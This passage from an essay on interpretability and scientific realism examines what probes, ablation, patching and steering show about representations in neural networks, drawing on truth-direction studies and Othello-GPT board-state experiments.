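In the first row the argument works, even though most systems fail. In the second, successes are so rare that inaccurate systems could account for most of them. The third row changes only *l*, how often inaccurate systems succeed, and the result drops from 75% to 23%. Vafa and colleagues' taxi and orbit models predicted very well without an accurate model of the streets or the forces, so *l* may be high when the test is to predict more data of the same kind. It is presumably lower when the test involves new conditions. There is also a problem with *s*, because researchers tend to publish the systems that work and not the ones that fail.

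Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel have since moved to a more modest conclusion. One sign of the change was a talk, *What’s hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, whose speaker raised two doubts about whether the earlier AI argument was as plausible as the traditional one. In *Explaining AI’s successes* (2026), they argue that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", entities that would count as representations if they were about something. Their example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts global weather.

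A quasi-representation is something like a vehicle whose content is left open. Some structure inside GraphCast might behave during the calculation just as a representation of a storm would, whether or not it is about storms. This avoids the problem about history, because a network that suddenly came into existence could have quasi-representations too. *Explaining AI's successes* adds that people who doubt that unobservable things in general exist can accept the new argument, since they may understand quasi-representations in a very thin sense.

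The thin sense makes the conclusion easier to believe but less informative. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel defend it against the charges that it is trivial and underspecified. It is not quite trivial, because a system could in principle succeed with a look-up table, and a stored answer does not play the role in a calculation that a representation of a storm would. Underspecification is the more serious problem. GraphCast's forecasts may give reason to think it contains some structure of this kind, but they do not show which of its internal states make up that structure.

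## Evidence from decoding internal states

GraphCast's forecasts cannot show which of its internal states, if any, stands for a storm. To look for such a state, researchers usually train a probe to predict from a network's activations whether the input has some property. If the probe predicts this accurately, they say that they can decode the property from the activations. Many then say that the network represents it.

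### How researchers build a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for internal states that separate true statements from false ones. Their procedure is typical:

1. Choose a property, in this case whether a statement is true.
2. Collect inputs and label them. "The city of Paris is in France" gets a 1, and the same sentence with "Australia" gets a 0.
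3. Run each input through the network and record the activations at one layer and one token. Poulis and colleagues used the full stop, because activations at the last token can draw on the whole sentence.
4. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. Test the classifier on statements that it has not seen.

Their classifier subtracts the average activations from each input's activations, multiplies each result by a learned weight, adds everything up and turns the sum into a probability:

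p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training set and w is the list of weights. For example, if h = (3, 1), μ = (1, 2) and w = (1, 0.5), the sum is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, and the probability is about 0.82. The weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction if the probe works.

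The researcher chooses the category in the first step, and the later steps can only show how well it fits. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes an example from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT, a network that plays legal Othello moves. Probes for black and white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Someone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

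A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used texts that list the coloured liquid in several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix it. They used a probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations of two early language models, BART and T5.

| Basis for the prediction | Beakers with every fact right |
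|---|---|
| BART's activations | 75.0% |
| T5's activations | 75.5% |
| Activations of a network with random weights | 64.9% |
| Assuming that no beaker has changed | 62.7% |

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text, so a probe can recover some of the text's content. Training therefore contributed closer to 10 percentage points than to 75. The advantage of training is clearer when the probe has to get every beaker in a situation right. It did so for 7.6% of situations with BART and 14.3% with T5, compared with 0.4% with random weights. These scores are low, and Li and colleagues describe the models' record of the situation as approximate and error-prone.

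### From decoding to representation

The step from "a probe can decode the property here" to "the network represents the property" is an abduction, and several other hypotheses would also explain the probe's success:

- The probe has learned the task itself. The activations might only identify the input, with the probe supplying the answer.
- The activations carry information about something else that goes with the property in the data, as fluffiness went with dogs in the earlier example.
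- The activations carry information about the property, but the rest of the network ignores it.

The hypothesis that a model contains information it does not use is a rival explanation only if representing something requires using the information, as Harding and Yetman hold. Testing on new inputs does not rule out any of these hypotheses.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to detect probes that learn the task themselves. They used ELMo, an older language model, and probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Such a probe could learn that "walk" goes with "verb", an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Testing the probe on new sentences would not reveal this, because it would already have seen most of the words.

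For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammatical knowledge can't help with these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scores 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity is 26.0 points.

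| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first layer, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe that memorises.

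That explanation also implies that selectivity does not isolate what the probe contributes, because accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its own method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has the same label everywhere in the control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label.

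Researchers still use selectivity, with good reason, but it addresses only one of the rival explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong, because a probe that detects fluffiness could also be highly selective on a task about dogs. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) more cautiously treat low selectivity as a reason to distrust a result. They also recommend comparing trends over a range of probe sizes, which guards against relying on probes that may do well by luck. A study of 12 layers and 3 properties, with 2 kinds of probe and 50 settings for each, involves 3,600 probes.

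A control is most useful when it tests for a shortcut the probe could plausibly use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurs. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

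### Information that a network encodes but does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their training task requires. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help distinguish the answers, and others on the same amount of ordinary data. They then used a probe to distinguish past from present tense in the networks' activations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.79% of the time after past-tense training and 82.93% after ordinary training.

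The probe could not have done this by memorising words, because the verbs in its test set did not appear in its training set. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

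In a further experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used a task that depended only on the first letter of each string of letters. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* well above chance, although this was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may retain details of its input that it doesn't need.

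Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property and seeing whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe for the property on BERT's activations and deleted the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

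| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

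Probes could detect where phrases start and end from BERT's internal states, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Removing information about part of speech harmed its predictions far more than removing random directions did. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed prediction, although six is too few to establish much.

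The sixth property, a word's grammatical relation to other words, shows a limit of the method. Removing it meant removing 738 of the 768 directions at that layer, which reduced word prediction accuracy to 7.1%. But removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop came from removing so many directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses this property, but the evidence is much weaker than for part of speech.

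In the phrase tests, BERT was right 94% of the time because it could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end reduced it to 56.2%. These losses are small, but slightly larger than those from removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. So the experiment shows only that BERT hardly needs this information at the last layer.

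### Decoding from brain recordings

Neuroscientists, who also train classifiers on recordings of brain activity to tell what a person is looking at, faced the same problem earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Grootswagers and colleagues (2018), who could decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system. Activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorised what they saw. If the brain used all the information that can be decoded from it, all of those areas should have been relevant to behaviour. The paper also cites Ritchie and colleagues (2019) for the point that a classifier may decode information that plays no part in producing behaviour.

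Decoding studies can be strengthened by testing whether the decoded activity is related to behaviour. If people rely on a certain brain area to recognise animals, the pictures whose activity patterns are hardest to classify should also be the ones people are slowest to recognise. A match would support this hypothesis but not prove it, because blur might both slow recognition and produce unclear patterns everywhere, including in areas that contribute nothing to the decision. In a neural network, a researcher can delete the pattern and run the same picture again, which is rarely possible with a person.

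Hu and colleagues treat the brain studies and the experiments by Ravichander's and Elazar's groups as evidence that information can be available in a system without being used in its computation. The comparison is fair, but the experiments rule out different things. Ravichander and colleagues designed a task for which tense was useless. The brain studies found only that activity in some areas did not predict one kind of behaviour, and those areas may contribute to another kind.

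### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes are popular partly because many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues stated it in 2022 as the claim that "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods instead of testing it.

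The hypothesis has a strong version, that networks represent all their features linearly, and a weak one, that they represent some of them linearly. Later studies have produced counterexamples to the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant. The survey therefore recommends testing one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named place and on a named dataset. It also gives precise conditions for the two claims mentioned earlier:

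- Formation: some linear formula predicts the feature from the activations with an average error of at most ε, a tolerance that the researcher sets in advance.
- Use: a specified change to the activations produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

Probing can support only the claim about formation, and even that claim depends heavily on how much probe error the survey's definition tolerates. The linear probe on ELMo was wrong about 2.8% of real parts of speech and 28.8% of random labels. A tolerance of 5% counts only the real parts of speech as linearly represented, but a tolerance of 30% also counts the random labels, which nobody thinks ELMo learned, since Hewitt and Liang invented them. The definition would be better if it also required the error to be well below that of a control.

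The term "representation formation" also suggests more than its definition covers, which is only that the activations carry information about the feature. The term is harmless if readers remember the definition, but "the model linearly represents truth" sounds like a much larger discovery than "a linear formula can predict which of these statements are true".

A feature may be linearly decodable simply because certain words often occur together. The survey reports that Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear relations between countries and their capitals in two language models, but not between companies and their chief executives. The linear relations tended to appear where the two names often occurred together in the training text. This fits Barenholtz's finding that simple word associations can account for much of the apparent map in Llama-2.

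### Probes for truth

A probe that could identify what a language model takes to be true might be used to detect lies, so researchers have tested truth probes unusually hard. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy. Burns and colleagues had already tried to find truth probes without labels, by searching for a direction in the model's activations that classified a statement and its negation oppositely.

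Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". According to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they tested the methods on LLaMA 30b, an earlier model from Meta. The probes described earlier that failed on negated sentences were Azaria and Mitchell's. They failed even when their training data included some other negated sentences.

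Levinstein and Herrmann attribute this to other properties that coincide with truth in the data. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is well settled, and such statements also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe trained for accuracy could pick up any of these properties, and so could one trained for coherence, because truth is not the only coherent property. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think that separating truth from these other properties will be harder than adding negations to the data.

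#### Why the probes failed on negations

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models and report their main results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

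This is more informative than a score near chance, because a probe must be tracking something consistent to be so consistently wrong. One candidate is whether the sentence pairs a city with its own country:

| Statement | City matches country? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

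A probe for matching pairs gives the same answers as a probe for truth in the first two rows, but is wrong every time in the last two. Poulis and colleagues do not say that the early direction represents matching pairs in particular, but they conclude that early probes may capture surface features instead of truth.

In the middle layers, probes trained on the simple statements also worked on the negated ones. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses with negation, and how much lay along one that does not. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.1 at layer 7 and about 0.33 each at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that does not reverse was dominant. Bürger and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that models represent truth with a pair of such directions, but they had studied only layer 12, where the model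 is partway through the shift from the first direction to the second.

#### How far truth directions generalise

Matching cities with countries cannot explain everything that truth probes do, because Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported probes that transferred between quite different subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with the accuracy of a classifier given only the wording of the statements, without activations. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified about 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier scored 49%, so wording alone does not explain the probes' accuracy.

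The same probes did much worse when researchers trained them only on "larger than" and tested them on "smaller than", although this test looks easier. The floor, set by a classifier that uses only the wording, was 0%, as one would expect. If "seventy is larger than fifty" is true, then "seventy is smaller than fifty" is false, so a classifier that has learned which number words go with truth gets every answer backwards. The probe for a model with 13 billion parameters was right only 7% of the time, and the probe for one with 70 billion was right 55% of the time. Training on both comparisons breaks the link between number words and truth, which may be why the probes trained that way transferred so well.

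A more varied training set can rule out rival explanations, but it also gives the researcher more influence over the result. Poulis and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one task did not transfer to others, and that transfer improved after training on more than 40 datasets. The model may have one truth direction that takes many datasets to locate, or it may have many narrower directions, for truths about geography, arithmetic and so on, which the probe has learned to add up. Gurnee and Tegmark conceded that separate yes-or-no directions for each country could similarly produce an apparent map.

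Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly favours a limited version of the claim. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts. For arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and for statements that required counting how many of five cities were in a given country, they appeared in later layers and generalised less well. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and could make probes for simple facts transfer better. Poulis and colleagues summarise several other studies with similar results:

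- Bao and colleagues (2025) found that truth probes transferred well to simple logical variations of a statement, but less well to harder question sets.
- Schouten and colleagues (2025) could change a probe's verdict on a statement by putting a premise before it.
- Haller and colleagues (2025) corrupted the statements and found the probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested.
- Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the type of truth (empirical, logical or fictional) limits how far a truth direction generalises.

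These results are evidence against a single truth direction that a researcher could find on one set of easy statements and then apply to anything the model reads. They do not show that the models lack anything like a representation of truth. A model might well work out whether a sum is correct later than it recalls where Paris is, or in a different way.

Testing a probe on common misconceptions may not show whether it tracks truth or popular belief. Suppose a probe marks "the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" as true. The direction it uses might track what people believe, or it might track what the model represents as true, if the model has learned the same misconception. The probe's output is the same in both cases, so a researcher would need other evidence about what the model has learned.

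A probe's verdict also sometimes conflicts with the model's answer. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by a different Liu and colleagues that documented such cases with truth probes. The model may have had the right information and answered wrongly anyway, as someone hoping for a lie detector might say, or the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use to answer. To decide between these explanations, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

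## Evidence from changing internal states

Researchers deliberately change a network's internal state to test whether the network uses the information that a probe has found. They call this change an intervention.

Yetman expects a change to a representation to alter the system's behaviour in ways that fit what the state supposedly represents, so not every effect is good evidence of representation. If a direction in Llama-2 represents latitude, pushing a city's activations along it should make the model answer as though the city were further north. If the model only starts writing gibberish, the direction affects its output, but perhaps not because it represents latitude.

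### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers interrupt an ordinary run at a chosen layer, change something and let the remaining layers finish. They mostly do this in three ways:

- In ablation, they remove part of a state, by setting some activations to zero or to their average, or by deleting a direction. Elazar and colleagues did this to BERT.
- In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, save some activations from one run and put them in the same place in the other. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, those activations carry something that matters to the difference.
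- In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations.

The toy network described earlier has three activations and reads latitude from the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each method changes the network's state for Cairo differently.

| Change | Cairo's activations | Latitude read from them |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.5, −1, 0.5) | 30 |
| Ablate the direction | (2, −1, −1.5) | 0 |
| Patch in Oslo's state | (1, 2, 5.5) | 60 |
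| Steer by 2.5 along the direction | (5, −1, 2.5) | 60 |

The last column was bound to change, because it only applies the probe's formula to new numbers. The test is how these numbers affect the rest of the network. Suppose someone asks whether Cairo is north of Rome. If the network normally answers no but answers yes after steering, its later layers use this direction. If the answer stays the same, they probably don't use it, at least for this question.

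In this example, ablation gives Cairo the equator's value, 0, rather than removing its latitude. Patching copies Oslo's whole state, including the second activation, so a new answer might come from some other difference between the two cities. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that patching results vary with how researchers alter the comparison input and measure the effect.

### Setting a state instead of observing it

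P(Y | Z = z) is the probability of Y in cases where Z happens to equal z. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced another expression, P(Y | do(Z = z)), for the probability of Y when someone sets Z to z. The two probabilities can be very different.

In the earlier example, 500 photographs show a dog and 500 do not, and an on-or-off state correctly indicates which in 90% of cases. Suppose the network labels exactly the 500 dog photographs "dog", but it does this through other units and nothing in the network uses the state. Of the 500 photographs that turn the state on, 450 get the label "dog", so P(dog | on) is 0.9. If a researcher forces the state on for all 1,000 photographs, the labels do not change, so P(dog | do(on)) is 0.5. In another network, the label might follow the state in 90% of cases, whatever the photograph shows.

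| Share of photographs labelled "dog" | Nothing reads the state | The label follows the state |
|---|---|---|
| When the state happens to be on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| When a researcher turns it on | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| When a researcher turns it off | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Researchers cannot distinguish these networks by observation alone. The photographs that turn the state on mostly show dogs, and in the first network other units respond to the dogs and produce the label. When researchers intervene, they set the state themselves, so it no longer depends on the photograph. The result still doesn't show whether the state represents dogs or fluffiness.

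### Training Othello-GPT on lists of moves

Researchers have combined probes and interventions most thoroughly on a small network that plays Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board that starts with four discs on it. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

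In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per layer at each move. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where players can move. It started with no information about the rules, the board or which squares are neighbours. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, with each game given only as a list of squares.

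On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so 99.98% of the top predictions were legal. A look-up table of whole games could not have done this. (Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the copy may have met some of the test boards, but not by those moves.)

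These figures count only the network's top prediction. *How High Is 0.6?* rechecked them on 1,000 random games and reports that the top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time, and 98.67% of the time just after a player had to pass. The list of moves does not mark passes. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) adds up the probability that the network gives to illegal moves. The total stays low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

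Li and colleagues next trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, had error rates as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong at least 25.4% of the time on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a probe with an extra layer might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network.

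### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses what the probes found, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They took an unfinished game and chose one square to change, for example E6 from white to black.
2. They ran the network as far as its fourth layer.
3. They adjusted the activations for the latest move, in small steps, until the probe reported the changed board.
4. They let the next layer compute its activations, adjusted those in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
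5. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the changed board.

Li and colleagues left the earlier moves unedited. Because later layers also draw on those moves and partly undo the change, the researchers repeated the edit at each layer.

If a changed board had ten legal moves, the researchers compared them with the network's top ten predictions. Nine correct predictions would count as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move missed. Across 1,000 boards that legal play could produce, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions before the edit. Because errors come in pairs, at least 94% of the cases had none.

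Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have stored continuations for such boards. It is also hard to see what the edited state would represent if it represented only the moves so far. The result therefore favours the view that the state represents the board rather than the list of moves.

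Li and colleagues also changed squares one at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In almost all cases, the squares that mattered most were the ones that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because expert players also choose moves for strategic reasons.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) concludes that these experiments provide evidence that Othello-GPT learned a representation of the board and that this representation plays a role in its predictions. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng went further, writing that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* argues that calling the representation a world model does not establish understanding.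 Ng's conclusion also needs evidence from language models, since Othello-GPT has processed only Othello moves.

Evidence suggests that sequence models do not rely on the board in every task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained several networks on a small sample of the labels. They checked whether lists of moves that led to the same board got the same label. On their scale, where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. The pretrained transformer was also worse at giving different labels to different boards (0.624 against 0.843). This does not contradict the edits, which concern next-move prediction, because a network can use the board for the task it was trained on without relying on it to learn another.

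### Why "mine or yours" worked better than "black or white"

Li and colleagues were wrong about the form of the representation. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes described earlier were much better at distinguishing "mine" (a disc of the player about to move) from "yours" (a disc of the opponent) than black from white.

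Writing the categories as numbers makes the reason clear. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| About to move | Disc | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |

A disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. Suppose the network stores m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe can only compute a sum am + bt + c, where a, b and c are fixed. To separate the colours, this sum would have to be positive for both combinations of m and t that make a disc black, and negative for both that make it white. But the two sums for black add up to 2c, as do the two for white, and 2c cannot be both positive and negative. So no linear probe can recover the colours from m and t. A probe with an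 extra layer can effectively multiply them, which explains its success. It converted the network's category into the researchers' category, though it did not compute the whole board itself.

*How High Is 0.6?* measures how well a classifier can predict each square from a record of who played there and when, ignoring all changes of colour. The classifier got about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74.5% right, so its accuracy was no evidence that the network keeps track of which discs change colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 98.6% right, which closes 92% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect one.

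Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the board. Instead of many small adjustments, they added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations, v is the direction and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02, compared with 0.11 and 2.73 respectively.

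Nanda and colleagues see a danger here of "projecting our preconceptions". The rules treat the two players alike, so a network that predicts legal moves only needs to distinguish the discs of whoever moves next from the opponent's, even though black and white are the obvious categories to someone looking at a board. This is a good example of van Fraassen's bad-lot objection, because Li and colleagues had compared linear and nonlinear codes for colour without considering the better hypothesis, a linear code for whose disc it is. Their edits still worked almost perfectly, which shows that an edit can succeed even when the researcher has misdescribed the state.

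*MetaOthello* (2026) suggests that edits can also succeed without exactly the right direction. In transformers trained on more than one version of Othello, directions from the classic game could steer boards in a variant called DelFlank with accuracy comparable to that of DelFlank's own directions, even though the two sets were only moderately similar.

Interventions can also show that a network does not use a representation that a probe can detect. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board linearly, but only deep networks use this encoding to make predictions.

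### Many local rules instead of one method

Othello-GPT seems to rely on many rules about small parts of the board, rather than updating the board after every move as a person following the game would. It cannot make these updates one layer at a time, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is reasonable because the new disc may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But the rule doesn't account for whether D4 holds the disc needed at the other end of the line, so it will sometimes be wrong.

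Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a flow chart of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7.

They then used ablation to test whether the neurons detect the patterns that the trees linked them to. For each square, they picked two patterns of discs that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They ablated the neurons linked to the diagonal, then compared positions where only the diagonal made the move legal with positions where only the row did. If the neurons detect the diagonal, ablation should have a much larger effect in the diagonal positions. The results were weaker near the centre of the board, but the difference was clear over the other 48 squares.

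| Effect on the move's probability | Diagonal positions | Row positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

This is good evidence that the neurons do roughly what the trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the diagonal positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to detect that the move is legal. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also mention work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following rules of this kind.

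The local rules are compatible with the network representing the board. They describe how it computes the board and the legal moves, and the edits test whether its predictions depend on the result. But the rules count against the idea that Othello-GPT has learned a short general procedure like the one in a rule book. A mixture of approximate rules may also explain why it still makes occasional mistakes, even though a short program can follow the rules of Othello perfectly.

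The network sometimes computes the legal moves before the whole board. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the whole board, and the full set of legal moves, could first be read correctly. From about move 30, the moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet when they edited the network's internal board in these late positions, the predictions still followed the edit, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988 without it. They suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task.

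### How interventions can mislead

#### Compensation and disruption

If two parts of a network can each do the same job, removing one may have no effect. Suppose an output is the larger of two activations, and both equal 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. A researcher who ablated them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work that found something similar in language models. When researchers ablated attention heads (components that move information between tokens), later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. Researchers call this self-repair. Nanda and colleagues suggest self-repair as one reason they had to edit several layers before Othello-GPT's predictions changed. They also suggest a simpler reason, which is that later layers still receive unedited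 information from earlier ones.

The opposite can happen too. Zebra finches stop singing normally as soon as researchers temporarily silence a certain part of the brain. If researchers permanently destroy the same part, the birds' singing is impaired at first but then recovers. Someone who had only silenced the part might conclude that the song depends on it. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so its effect does not show what the silenced part does on its own.

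The comparison with networks is limited because a finch recovers over time, while a network with fixed weights can only compensate within a single run, using components it already has. But an ablation can disrupt a network much as silencing disrupts a brain, because later layers may receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. This is partly why researchers often set activations to their average instead of zero.

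#### Edits that open a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues pointed out that a patch can work through a route that the network does not normally use. In an invented example, a layer has three activations. The first is 1 for dogs and 0 for other animals, but the rest of the network does not use it. The second is always 0. The third matches the first, and the network outputs "dog" if the second and third add up to more than 0.4. A dog therefore gives (1, 0, 1), a cat gives (0, 0, 0), and only the third activation normally affects the output.

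A researcher studies the direction that gives equal weight to the first and second activations. Dogs score higher on it than cats, so her probe works. She then patches the dog's value along this direction into the cat's run, which changes the cat's state to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The second and third activations now add up to 0.5, so the network outputs "dog". The probe and the patch both succeed, even though the first activation has no effect on the output and the second is the same for every input.

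She could discover the mistake by patching the activations separately. Copying only the dog's first activation gives (1, 0, 0), and copying only its second leaves the cat's state unchanged. Neither makes the network answer "dog". A dormant route is less likely to explain the Othello edits, because it would have to produce the right legal moves on nearly all of 2,000 altered boards.

#### Causal relevance and causal role

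Even a sound intervention may show only that a component matters. Cutting a radio's power cord stops the music, but the cord doesn't represent the tune. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it affects the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does to produce the behaviour). The same effect may fit several accounts of that role.

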